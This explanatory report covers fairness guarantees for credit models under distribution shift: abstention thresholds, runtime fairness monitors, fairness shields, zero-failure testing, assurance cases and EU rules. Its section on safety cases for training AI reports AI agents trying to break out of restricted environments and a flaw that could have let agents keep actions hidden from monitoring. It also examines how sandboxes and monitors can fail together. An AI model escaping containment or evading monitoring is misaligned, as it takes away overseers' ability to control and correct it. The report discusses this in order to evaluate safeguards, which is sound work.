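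Jones and colleagues studied how a model's confidence scores are distributed within a group, counting the scores for wrong answers as negative. They proved that if the distribution is symmetric and of a common type, such as a bell curve, declining to decide unsure cases raises accuracy when the model is right about more than half the group and lowers it otherwise. With a lopsided distribution, as in B, accuracy can fall even when the model starts out right about more than half the group. As a partial remedy, they trained models to do as well as possible on the worst group, and declining unsure cases then improved accuracy in the worst groups as well as on average. This training requires a record of each person's group, which a lender may not have.

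### The price of a delay

How unsure a model must be before it declines depends on how bad a mistake is compared with a delay. Let $e$ be the model's chance of error on a case, $r$ the officer's chance of error on the same case, $c_w$ the cost of a wrong decision and $c_d$ the cost of the review and the wait. Declining is worthwhile if

$$e > r + \frac{c_d}{c_w}.$$

If a wrong decision is 20 times as bad as a review and the officer errs on 10% of such cases, the model should decline to decide whenever its own chance of error is above 15%. But this threshold depends on whose losses count. A wrongful refusal loses the lender some interest, while the roofer may lose his van and his work. If the lender counts only its own loss and treats a wrong decision as four times as bad as a review, the threshold rises to 35%. A roofer whose refusal has a 25% chance of being wrong would see an officer under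 the first threshold but be refused automatically under the second.

Abstention also delays some groups more than others. If the model declines to decide for 30% of group A and 40% of group B, and a review takes three weeks, applicants wait an average of 6.3 days in A and 8.4 days in B. Applicants unfamiliar to the model, such as immigrants without a credit history, may wait every time they apply. Jones and colleagues leave the harms of abstention and their unequal distribution to future research.

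Passing declined cases to an officer doesn't guarantee better decisions. That depends on the officer's error rate on those cases, which are often hard for people too. An officer who has never met a similar applicant has no more outcome data than the model. Her advantage is that she can ask for a rent book or call an employer. If she has only ten minutes and the same file as the model, she may just add delay and her own prejudices.

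Loan officers are likely to have too little time for review when a shift makes the method decline to decide many cases. In the engineering tests, the weighted method declined 85% of cases on average. If a shift caused that rate at a lender with 1,900 applications a month, officers would have to review 1,615 files. At 200 files each per month, that takes about eight full-time officers, and the lender may have hired two. It may then automatically refuse every applicant whose case the method declined to decide. This would exclude people unlike those in the lender's data, and because the lender would never lend to them, it would never get the data the method needs to decide such cases.

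### Calibrated predictions and wrongful decisions

A perfectly calibrated model can still lead to wrongful decisions, partly because its risk estimates depend on what the lender asks applicants. If 100 roofers apply for loans and 30 of them would default, a model that uses only their trade gives each a 30% risk. A second model also uses whether they have a full order book, and gives the 50 who do a 10% risk and the other 50 a 50% risk. Both models are calibrated if defaults occur at those rates. A lender that refuses anyone above 25% would reject all 100 under the first model, including the 50 who could have shown a full order book if asked.

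A decision can also help make a prediction come true. Suppose the lender charges a high interest rate to people with a predicted risk of 30%, and 30% of them default. Only 20% would have defaulted at a lower rate. The prediction is calibrated and seems to justify the high rate, even though the high rate caused a third of the defaults.

The lender can still certify a miss rate for applicants who are exchangeable with its old loans, or a long-run miss rate if it learns every outcome. It can also certify its procedure, for instance that every applicant whose set contains both outcomes reaches an officer and gets an answer within five days. A proof that the software sends all such cases to an officer holds under any distribution shift, and the lender can check its records to see whether officers meet the deadline. But after a shift, the wrongly refused roofer's set may contain only "defaults",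 and the procedure would then not send his case to an officer.

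## Monitoring decisions after deployment

A rule that sends doubtful cases to an officer is applied to one applicant at a time, so it can miss a problem that appears only in the totals, such as a growing gap between two groups' approval rates. A runtime monitor is a separate program that keeps such totals while a system is in use. It can do this under any distribution shift, because it records what has happened instead of predicting it. But a monitor often needs thousands of decisions to establish that something is wrong, and those decisions have already affected people by then.

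### What a monitor calculates

In the simplest case, the monitor receives each applicant's group and the lender's decision. It counts the applicants and approvals in groups A and B, and after each decision it updates the gap in approval rates and a margin of error. To monitor equal opportunity, it must also receive information about which applicants would repay.

The monitor does not need the model's code, weights or training data, because these properties depend only on groups, decisions and outcomes. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, treat the lender as an unknown source of events, and their monitors updated each estimate in less than a millisecond. A regulator could run such a monitor without seeing the lender's trade secrets. The undecidability results don't prevent this, because the monitor doesn't have to predict what the lender's program will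 do next.

An outside monitor depends on honest records. If staff discourage some people from applying, those people never enter the counts. The monitor also can't reveal the reasons for decisions, so it would give the same verdict on both imaginary lenders Hardt and colleagues described.

### How many decisions it takes

Suppose the lender has approved 500 of 1,000 applicants in A and 400 of 1,000 in B. Among these people the gap is exactly 10 percentage points. But some of it may be luck, so the gap in the underlying probabilities of approval could be smaller or larger. Hoeffding's inequality limits the effect of luck. If the $n$ decisions in a group are independent and each has the same probability $p$ of approval, the observed rate $\hat p$ satisfies

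$$P(|\hat p - p| \ge \epsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}.$$

To be wrong with a probability of at most $\delta$, the monitor therefore needs a margin of

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Allowing a 2.5% risk of error in each group gives 95% confidence in the gap between them. With $n = 1{,}000$ decisions per group, the margin is $\sqrt{\log(80)/2000} \approx 0.047$ for each group. The errors in the two groups may add up, so the gap is known to within about 9.4 points, and an observed gap of 10 points means a true gap between 0.6 and 19.4 points. Estimating the gap to within 2 points requires a margin of 1 point in each group, which takes $\log(80)/(2 \times 0.01^2) \approx 22{,}000$ decisions per group.

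Assuming that the largest errors occur in both groups at once is pessimistic. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, mention that a tighter margin is possible when the groups are independent. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference between the groups gives a margin of 6.1 points after 1,000 decisions per group, and reaching a margin of 2 points takes about 9,200 decisions per group. The usual formula with standard errors gives 4.3 points after the same 1,000 decisions, but it is an approximation that can fail in small samples, while Hoeffding's inequality holds for any number of decisions.

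### Checking after every decision

These margins apply to a single check planned in advance, but a monitor that recalculates after each decision can be wrong many times. If a lender ran a separate check with a 5% risk of error on each month's applicants, the chance of at least one wrong interval in a year would be $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%. Checks on a running total overlap, so the risk grows more slowly. Even so, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness* that over an unlimited run such a monitor will almost surely be wrong at some point.

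They call a monitor pointwise sound if, at any given time, its current interval is right with 95% probability. It is uniformly sound if there is a 95% probability that all of its intervals are right, including future ones. The second standard requires a wider margin:

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1.1\left(2\log\left(\pi \log(n)/\sqrt{6}\right) + \log(2/\delta)\right)}{n}}.$$

After 1,000 decisions per group, the gap is then known only to within about 19.6 points, and narrowing that margin to 2 points takes about 108,000 decisions per group. The wide margin allows an auditor to check the results at any time and stop as soon as they look alarming. An auditor who plans four checks can instead divide the 5% risk between them, which gives a margin of 10.7 points at a check with 1,000 decisions per group.

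### When the approval rate changes

Both formulas assume that each group's probability of approval stays the same. Suppose the gap is 10 points over the first 10,000 decisions per group. Then group B's large employer closes, and the gap jumps to 18. After another 1,000 decisions per group, the gap over the whole period is 10.7 points, with a margin of 2.8 for a single check. This is a good estimate of the average gap since monitoring began, but the current gap is far outside the interval. If the monitor uses only the latest 1,000 decisions per group, it reports 18 points with a margin of 9.4. This interval contains the current gap, but it also contains the old gap of 10, so it does not show that the gap has changed.

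A system may also alternate between states that the monitor cannot observe. Suppose a lender approves 90% of applicants when it has money to spare and 10% when funds are short, and each phase usually lasts for thousands of decisions. A monitor that assumes a constant rate will soon report, with high confidence, a long-run rate close to 90%, even though the true rate may be 50%. Henzinger and colleagues (2025) handle such cases by modeling the lender as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. Their method requires that the chain has already settled into its long-run pattern and that an upper limit is known for its mixing time, roughly the number of steps after which its starting state no longer matters. With a mixing time of $\tau$, Cano and colleagues' formula for an approval rate has a margin of error $3\sqrt{\tau}$ times as wide as Hoeffding's. If $\tau$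 is 100 decisions, the same precision requires 900 times as much data.

A monitor can track a changing quantity if it is given the effect of each event on that quantity. In a lending simulation from the 2023 paper by Henzinger and colleagues, borrowers gain one point on their credit score when they repay and lose one when they default, within fixed limits. The monitor estimates the difference between two groups' average scores. If 300 of a group's 1,000 members have repaid and 100 have defaulted, and no one has reached a limit, the group's average has risen by 0.2 points. The monitor takes each score it has observed, subtracts the change in the average up to that moment, and averages the results to estimate the group's starting average. It then adds 0.2 points to estimate the current average.

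In the simulation, these estimates followed the true difference closely. A lender that only maximised its own reward ended up with a fairer distribution of scores than one that enforced equal opportunity in every decision, and the monitor detected this without information about either policy. But the method assumes that the monitor has the rule for how scores change and immediate data on whether each borrower repays. If scores also fall because people who lost their jobs miss payments to other companies, the rule is incomplete and the estimate moves away from the true difference.

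| What the monitor estimates | What one has to assume |
|---|---|
| The gap in approval rates so far | Only that the records are accurate |
| The gap between constant probabilities of approval | Decisions are independent and the probabilities never change |
| The long-run average of a system with hidden states | The system is a settled Markov chain with a known limit on its mixing time |
| The current value of a changing average | The monitor knows how each event changes it |
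| The long-run gap of an arbitrary system | No monitor can estimate this reliably |

### Records and forecasts

Cano and colleagues prove the last row of the table with a simple example. One lender refuses every applicant forever. Another refuses every applicant until some point far in the future, then approves everyone. Until that point, a monitor receives the same data from both lenders, but their long-run approval rates are 0% and 100%. This is the same argument as the one about two worlds with the same records, except that the unobserved cases are future applicants instead of an unfamiliar group.

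Without assumptions, a monitor can certify only what the system has done so far in the current run. For example, it can certify that from January to today, a lender's approval rates for groups A and B differed by 10 percentage points. That statement stays true whatever happens later. A claim that the gap will stay below 15 points next year is a forecast, and it needs an argument that the conditions behind it will last. A proof about the model, where one is possible, also covers future runs.

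After a lender has made 10,000 decisions in a group, the next 100 can change the group's overall approval rate by at most about 1 percentage point, because they make up only about 1% of the total. This limit requires no assumptions, but it doesn't protect the next 100 applicants, since the lender could refuse them all without changing the overall rate much.

### RTLola and FairMon

Information about one person often arrives in pieces. A court may receive a defendant's COMPAS score in January and learn of a new offence 14 months later. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) handles this with RTLola, a language for specifying what a monitor should calculate from a stream of timed events. The monitor links events about the same person, waits until the outcome is final and adds the person to their group's totals. It issues an alert if the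 gap between groups exceeds a limit.

The first few cases could easily cause false alerts. If a company hires the first two men who apply and rejects the first two women, the gap is 100 points. To prevent this, the monitor adds imaginary cases to each group. It estimates a rate as

$$\frac{s + \gamma\kappa}{n + \kappa},$$

where $s$ of $n$ people were hired, $\gamma$ is a prior guess at the rate and $\kappa$ is the weight of that guess. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 24$, the estimates are 54% for men and 46% for women, and the gap of 8 points is below the limit of 10.

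Baumeister and colleagues tested these settings on simulated hiring. The monitor issued no alerts for a company that hired 50% of men and 50% of women. For a company that hired 50% of men and 20% of women, it issued alerts constantly from about the 85th time step. In a simulation of university seminars, the results depended heavily on the settings. With $\kappa = 80$, a random lottery for places caused 187 times as many alerts as a method designed to equalise acceptance rates, but with $\kappa = 30$ it caused about 6 times as many. A lottery favours nobody in advance, so it is debatable whether it should cause any alerts.

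The alerts compare a single estimate with the limit, so they have no stated error probability, unlike a Hoeffding interval. A large $\kappa$ also delays detection of real gaps. With $\kappa = 100$ and a true gap of 12 points, the estimate exceeds 10 points, on average, only after about 500 relevant cases per group.

Baumeister and colleagues used that value of $\kappa$ for the COMPAS scores from Broward County. The monitor could not produce a result for the first two years, because a high-risk label counts as a false positive only if the defendant does not reoffend within two years. After that, it established in less than a month that the error rates of black and white defendants differed by more than 10 points. They consider the two-year delay unimportant for a tool that courts use for much longer. This is reasonable for judging the tool, but the later result doesn't help the defendants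 scored during the delay.

*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a later tool from the same group, with live graphs and built-in commands for conditional probabilities. The commands reduce the COMPAS specification for true positive rates from 30 lines to 13, which makes it easier to check for mistakes. The tool can also read an EU database where large online platforms must report their content moderation decisions.

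The researchers used it to examine the Google Play Store in December 2025. Software made over 90% of the moderation decisions about Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content, the share often fell below 80%, but it approached 100% at weekends, which suggests that it depends on when German-speaking staff work. The figures do not measure whether decisions were correct, so they cannot show whether anyone got a worse one. Still, this shows that outsiders can monitor a company's decisions if the company has to publish them.

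### Late outcomes and small groups

A lender can monitor approval rates immediately, but it can't monitor equal opportunity directly because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The loan example that Cano and colleagues discuss avoids this problem by making the usual assumption that everyone's outcome becomes known. A real lender can still monitor the share of approved applicants who repay, which falls from 67% to 50% in group B when rents rise. But with the 24-month window that Kiefer and Mayock used, it won't have the full figure until two years after the first affected loans.

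Monitoring also takes a long time to produce results for small groups. A lender that gets 20 applications a month from one ethnic group needs more than four years to collect 1,000 decisions, and more than 90 years to collect 22,000. Pooling decisions from several lenders would be faster, but a fair lender's decisions could then hide an unfair lender's.

Even in a large group, detection comes after the first harms. Suppose the regulator's limit is a gap of 15 points, and the monitor starts counting afresh on the day the employer closes and the gap jumps to 18. If the observed gap is 18, the monitor can establish a violation only when the margin is below 3 points. A single check with the tighter version of Hoeffding's inequality needs about 4,100 decisions per group to reach that margin. With 900 applicants a month in B, the lender waits four and a half months. The uniformly sound margin given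 above requires about 47,000 decisions per group, which takes more than four years. The lender could accept 80% confidence for a single check and wait less than three months, but it would then have to investigate more false alarms.

### Detecting shift instead of unfairness

Since outcomes arrive late, many monitors instead compare recent inputs with the training data and raise an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain. This can give a warning within days, but many of the alarms will be false or unimportant. If a lender tests 30 features every month, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the tests are independent, there is a 79% chance of at least one false alarm a month. Dividing the 5% among the 30 tests lowers the monthly risk to about 5% but makes each test less sensitive.

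Alarms about real changes can also be unhelpful, because a change may barely affect the model's error rate. Suppose the self-employed share of applicants rises from 10% to 10.4%. With 100,000 files from each period, this rise is statistically significant. But if the model is wrong about 5% of salaried and 30% of self-employed applicants, as in an earlier example, its overall error rate rises only from 7.5% to 7.6%.

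*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labelled Truth Data* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) proposes comparing explanations of a model's predictions instead of its inputs. For each prediction, a standard method calculates how much each feature raised or lowered the score. A second program then tries to tell new applicants from old ones using only these contributions. If it succeeds, the way the model treats its inputs has changed. In a model that adds up weighted features, a feature with a weight of zero contributes nothing to any prediction, so a change in that feature alone sets off an alarm when inputs are compared but not when explanations are.

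In Mougan Navarro's experiments, explanations were a more sensitive indicator of changes in a model's behaviour than the distribution-shift methods he compared them with. Unlike monitoring approval rates, monitoring explanations requires access to the model, or at least the ability to run it many times. It also can't detect a change in repayment if applicants' files stay the same. For example, if rising rents make repayment harder but don't change the files, the model's explanations won't change either. An alarm from either monitor doesn't establish that decisions have become less fair, since some shifts leave fairness unchanged or improve it.

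### Altering decisions to keep a property

A monitor that only raises alarms relies on people to respond. A fairness shield changes some decisions before they take effect. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) presents shields that keep the gap between two groups within a limit at the end of a fixed number of decisions, such as 100.

The shield plans backwards from the final counts, assigning an infinite cost to any that violate the limit. For each earlier point, it calculates whether accepting or reversing the model's recommendation has the lower expected cost, given who is likely to apply next. The calculation depends only on the counts, not the order of applicants, so it takes about a second for 100 decisions. If a distribution shift makes the forecast of future applicants wrong, the shield may reverse more decisions than necessary, but the limit is still guaranteed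 to hold at the end because the shield directly controls the quantity being limited.

In the tests, models without a shield exceeded limits of 5 to 20 points in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity, while models with a shield never exceeded them. Some of these violations were probably due to chance, since a model that gives every applicant a 50% chance of approval will still exceed a 10-point limit in about 27% of sequences with 50 applicants per group. The shield also corrects these random gaps, which reduces accuracy. With a 10-point limit, accuracy fell by less than 9 percentage points in every test for demographic parity. For equal opportunity, it fell by about 2 to 60 points, with a drop of more than 50 on a set of German credit records.

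A lender can meet a fairness limit every quarter and still violate it over the year. Suppose it approves 80% of applicants from both groups in one quarter, when 900 people from A and 100 from B apply, and 20% from both groups in the next, when 100 from A and 900 from B apply. The approval rates are equal within each quarter, but over both quarters the lender has approved 74% of A and 26% of B. Cano and colleagues therefore also developed a dynamic shield, which takes past decisions into account when it plans the next period. It met the limit in all their tests, although the proof that it will do so applies only if enough people from each group appear.

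If a shield takes the past into account, an applicant's chances depend on who applied before. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on such shields, gives an example where the approval rate for group B is 35% over the first 1,000 decisions. The dynamic shield would then allow a rate of 72% for B in the next 1,000, while the rate for A stays at 50%. A person in B who applies in the first period may be refused even though an identical person is approved a few months later.

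A gentler version alters decisions at random, and more often the larger the gap is. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, prove that if the underlying approval rates are constant and known, such a shield can bring the gap to a chosen target in the long run. Suppose the lender wants to reduce the gap from 18 points to 10 after the employer closes. In the long run, the shield must reverse each approval in A and each refusal in B with a probability of

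$$\frac{0.18 - 0.10}{1 + 0.18} \approx 6.8\%.$$

For 1,000 applicants in A and 900 in B, the shield reverses about 34 approvals and 41 refusals, or 4% of all decisions. About 27 of the 34 people who lose their loans would have repaid. About 39 of the 41 who gain loans will default, because few of the people the model refuses in B are good risks. The shield meets the target, but it chooses at random whose decisions to change, and many of those people end up worse off. Cano and colleagues (2025) mention a milder alternative, separate cut-offs for the two groups, which would change only borderline decisions.

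The guarantee is weaker if the approval rates change in unknown ways. Cano and colleagues illustrate their method with two companies that compete for advertising space. Suppose each should get half of the advertisements. When a decision would increase the imbalance, the shield reverses it with probability $4(\mu - 0.5)^2$, where $\mu$ is one company's share so far. The theorem then guarantees only that the share will eventually stay between about 25% and 75%, however the underlying rate changes. A steeper function narrows this range but also makes the shield intervene more often at any given imbalance.

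## What partial guarantees are worth together

Tests cover the source distribution, bounds cover shifts of limited size, and detectors send some unfamiliar cases to a person. Each leaves a gap that another may partly fill, so a lender can try to combine them into a single figure for its future applicants. That figure is no more reliable than the least certain number used to calculate it.

### One combined calculation

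Suppose the lender wants to certify that it rarely refuses anyone because of a clerical error, a standard hardly anyone disputes. Its staff draw 3,000 past applications at random, check each against the original documents, correct any mistakes and rerun the model. They count a violation whenever a refusal becomes an approval, and they find none.

If a share $r_S$ of all decisions in the source distribution broke the rule, the chance of 3,000 random tests without a violation would be $(1 - r_S)^{3000}$. This is below 5% whenever $r_S$ is above about

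$$\frac{\log 20}{3000} \approx 0.1\%,$$

so the lender can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1%.

Next, the lender assumes that no kind of applicant will become more than five times as common. Let $S(k)$ and $T(k)$ be the shares of kind $k$ among old and new applicants, and $v(k)$ the share of decisions about that kind that break the rule. Then

$$r_T = \sum_k T(k)\,v(k) \le 5\sum_k S(k)\,v(k) = 5\,r_S \le 0.5\%.$$

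The rate could be that high. If the self-employed share rises from 10% to 50% and all violations involve self-employed people, a violation rate of 0.1% becomes 0.5%. The calculation also assumes that $v(k)$ stays the same. If a credit bureau starts to confuse people who share a surname, the rate can exceed the bound without a change in who applies.

Now suppose that 2% of new applicants belong to a group the tests never included, such as immigrants with foreign documents. The software may misread every one of their dates of birth, so the lender has to allow for a violation in every case. The bound rises to about 2.5%. If a detector sends 90% of these people to a loan officer who never breaks the rule, those left to the software make up only 0.2% of all applicants, and the bound falls to about 0.7%.

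The result depends heavily on how many unfamiliar applicants the detector catches.

| Share of unfamiliar applicants caught | Bound on the violation rate | Violations among 100,000 applicants, at most about |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% | 500 |
| 90% | 0.7% | 700 |
| 50% | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| None | 2.5% | 2,500 |

The 95% confidence applies only to the 0.1%. Past changes in the applicant pool may support the factor of five, and the lender's marketing plans may support the 2%. But nobody has measured the detector's 90% on applicants of the untested kind, because by assumption the lender has no examples of them. If it had enough examples to measure the detector, it could also test the model on them, and they would no longer be untested.

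Developers instead test detectors on substitutes. For example, the lender could leave all students out of the detector's training data and count how many of them it flags. A detector that catches 95% of students may still miss most people with forged payslips, because their files look ordinary. The weighted method that Lawal and colleagues tested similarly missed changes behind familiar-looking sensor readings.

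The lender can later measure the detector's 90% detection rate, at least in part. If staff review 5,000 random new files, they should find about 100 applicants of an unfamiliar kind. If the detector flagged 90 of them, a 95% interval for its true detection rate runs from about 83% to 95%. By then the lender has already made decisions about these people, and the method works only for differences that staff can recognise.

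It is also optimistic to assume that the loan officer never breaks the rule. Suppose the detector also flags 10% of familiar applicants, so that 11.6% of all applications go to an officer, and the officer breaks the rule in 5% of those cases. These violations add almost 0.6 percentage points to the bound, raising it to about 1.3%. Most of the increase comes from familiar applicants whom the model would probably have treated correctly.

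### Testing for rare violations

Engineers call the first step of this calculation zero-failure testing. Its result depends on details that a report of "no violations in 3,000 tests" leaves out. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) cites an argument that 14 runs without a failure may be enough to demonstrate 90% reliability with 90% confidence. If every run has the same probability of failure, 14 such runs give only 77% confidence, and 22 are needed to reach 90%. The argument for 14 must therefore rely on some further assumption.

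The tests also have to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 files came from 300 employers, ten from each, and the files from one employer always pass or fail together because they use the same payroll form. The lender then has only 300 independent tests, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.1%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) presents a theorem for finding a cautious level of confidence when the assumption of independence is in doubt, so an assessor can check how much a claim depends on that assumption.

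A zero-failure test also rejects many good systems. A model that breaks the rule in 0.05% of cases does so at half the rate that a 0.1% limit allows, but it has only a 22% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a violation. If the lender fixes the fault and reruns the same 3,000 files, a clean result is much weaker evidence, because the new version was built to pass them.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) considers a system whose expected failure rate is half the permitted one. To estimate a rate $\hat p$ to within a deviation $d$, the number of tests must be at least

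$$n \ge \left(\frac{z}{d}\right)^2 \hat p,$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With $\hat p$ and $d$ both equal to 0.05%, this gives about 7,700 tests. If the lender also wants to limit the risk of rejecting such a model to 10%, while keeping the risk of passing one at the 0.1% limit to 5%, it needs roughly 26,000.

The choice of cases can matter more than their number. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) starts from the operational profile, a list of the kinds of input a program receives and the probability of each. Testers look for the kinds of input that would raise the risk most if they became more common, and allocate additional tests to them. In the lender's random sample, about 300 of the 3,000 files came from self-employed people. Even if all 3,000 tests find no violations, the violation rate among the self-employed could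 be as high as 1%, so 1% is the lowest limit the lender can guarantee when the share of self-employed people is unknown.

Suppose the lender instead tests 1,500 files of each kind and finds no violation. With violation rates $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the two kinds, the chance of this result is about $e^{-1500(r_1 + r_2)}$, so $r_1 + r_2$ is at most 0.2% with 95% confidence. The overall violation rate is then at most 0.1% for an even mix and 0.2% for any mix. This is five times better than before, with the same number of tests. The lender needs to name the right kinds in advance, but it doesn't need to forecast their future mix.

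Testing still can't practically establish very low violation rates. Supporting a claim of at most one violation in a million decisions takes about 3 million tests without a violation, which is more than 130 years of applications for a lender that gets 1,900 a month. Aviation has the same difficulty. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), flight tests before certification might provide 1,000 flights, while an aircraft type may make 100 million to a billion flights over its lifetime.

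Under the paper's approach, a new aircraft type initially needs only enough evidence to cover its first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they help support the next six months with a larger fleet. The argument also uses an engineering assessment of how likely the software is to have no faults, so it doesn't rely on flight experience alone.

A lender could introduce a model in the same way, with 500 applicants in the first month and more later. This limits how many people an early mistake affects. But each expansion relies on the next period resembling the last. After five years of steady economic growth, the model would have a long clean record, but the lender would have hardly any evidence of how it would perform in a recession.

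### Assurance cases

A number such as 0.7% is hard to judge without the reasoning behind it. An assurance case sets out that reasoning as a written argument linking a claim about a system to its evidence and assumptions. When the claim is that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting, engineers call the argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments with a history in safety-critical industries.

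The author of an assurance case divides the main claim into smaller ones, gives the evidence for each, and records assumptions and known doubts. For the lender, it might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.1% of decisions about past applicants break the rule | 3,000 random tests without a violation | Staff may have missed violations |
| No familiar kind becomes more than five times as common | Changes in the applicant pool over 20 years | A new sales channel could change the pool faster |
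| At most 2% of applicants are of an untested kind | Marketing plans and early applications | Some new kinds may look familiar |
| The detector catches 90% of those | Tests on kinds left out of its training data | Real newcomers may differ from these |
| The officer follows the rule | Audit of 1,000 past reviews | A rush of cases may leave too little time |

The doubts can also be quantified. If staff would have noticed only 80% of violations, the first limit rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. If each of the five claims independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 59%. If one is false, the main claim could still be true, since another part of the system may have done better than expected, but the argument no longer establishes it.

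*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extends assurance cases from safety to ethics. It offers a reusable template for arguing that using a system is ethically acceptable in a particular setting. The template has four main principles: justice, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm) and respect for human autonomy, with transparency in a supporting role. The paper illustrates the template with an imaginary robo-taxi service in a city centre.

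Applying this structure to the lender raises questions that the 0.7% figure doesn't cover. Justice would require the lender to state which definition of fairness it uses and why, and respect for autonomy would require it to defend asking for bank statements that reveal an applicant's doctor and church. The principles can also conflict, because those same statements may help the lender avoid making harmful loans. The structure makes the lender justify its answer openly, but people who disagree about fairness may accept all the evidence and still reject the conclusion.

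Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, put more weight on how an organisation reaches its conclusions. They widen the safety case to include ethical, social and legal considerations, and base it on a form of project governance in which people take part in ethical deliberation. In lending, this could mean that borrowers help choose the claims the lender must defend. This approach suits questions that no test can settle. It also helps under distribution shift, because people whose rents have risen may report a problem that no application form records.

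An assurance case still requires judgement, and its author usually wants the system approved. A lender will find supporting evidence more easily if it is looking for support than if it is looking for mistakes, so it is worth having someone outside the project look for flaws in the argument, with access to the same evidence.

### Safety cases for training AI models

Developers of the most capable AI systems have begun to adopt this approach. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access through a configuration error. On September 29 it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them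 as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be challenging. The guidelines do not cover the use of finished models.

OpenAI resumed training on October 1. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), teams of its AI agents had earlier tried to break out of their restricted environments, and the company had fixed the flaws the agents found. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported several more weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

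By November OpenAI was describing safety cases as part of its process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model must pass a safety review before employees can use it outside research, and again before public release. Several layers of protection, including sandboxes and monitoring, are meant to limit the harm if one of them fails. The value of these layers depends on whether they fail together. If a sandbox and a monitor each miss one escape attempt in ten, both will miss the same attempt one time in 100 if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if the same flaw causes every miss.

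On November 30, OpenAI went further and proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI argues that common standards would let developers be careful without falling behind rivals, and cites its own losses from pausing.

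These proposals face the same problem as the lender's 90%. A more powerful model is a new kind of case, and tests of its predecessors may not show how well monitoring will work on it. Staged reviews help because developers can collect evidence from the new model before it gets wider access. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure the September guidelines would be enough, but thought they would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them. That seems fair, though outsiders can judge a safety case only if the developer lets them examine the argument and the evidence.

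### How regulators handle change

Aviation and driving regulators deal with shift mainly by limiting the conditions of use. They approve an aircraft for stated conditions, so a pilot may not fly into known icing unless the aircraft is approved for it. The equivalent for a self-driving car is its operational design domain, which might limit it to certain streets, below a certain speed and without snow. When the car reaches the edge of this domain, it has to stop safely or hand over control.

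A lender could similarly limit its certificate to applicants with a credit history, loans below \$20,000, and periods when unemployment is under 7%. If unemployment reaches 7%, the lender stops automatic decisions until someone retests the model. This replaces a forecast about the economy with a condition that anyone can check. But it protects people only from changes that someone thought to list, and a limit on unemployment would not have helped when rents rose. Likewise, the Cruise taxi had permission to operate in the city where it dragged the pedestrian.

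Machine learning also fits awkwardly into existing certification. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) reports the views of a working group with members from Airbus, Renault, the French railways and other companies. The group points out that data, rather than a programmer's instructions, determine what a trained model does. The main challenges it identifies include specifying what the system should do and showing that the data represent the conditions of use. The group considered only models that finish learning before deployment, so a model that a lender refits every month would fall outside its analysis unless the lender treats each version as a new system.

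The EU's AI Act applies to a wider range of decisions. TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026) lists hiring and credit scoring among the uses the Act classes as high-risk. Before selling a high-risk system, the company that supplies it, called the provider, must show through a conformity assessment that it meets requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. For credit scoring, the provider generally does this assessment itself. After the sale, the provider must monitor how the system performs. A substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider planned the change and documented it in the original assessment.

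Distribution shift alone does not trigger a reassessment, because the model has not been modified. If a large employer closes and the applicants change, monitoring has to detect the problem. If the provider then redesigns the model, the new version may need its own assessment. Under amendments described in Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), a company that takes over as provider after such a change can get technical documentation, details of known limitations and access for testing from the original provider.

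Most of this is not yet in force for lenders. The high-risk duties for uses such as credit scoring were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2, 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 21, 2026) gives the same dates. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A system that conforms to an official standard counts as meeting the corresponding requirement, but by October 2026 only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, covering how a provider manages quality.

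*EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), written before the EU adopted the delay, explains that systems already on the market by the deadline need not comply unless someone significantly changes them. (Systems for public authorities have until the end of 2030.) A lender with an exempt model would then have a reason not to redesign it, even after a shift has made it unfair, because a redesign could bring the full set of duties.

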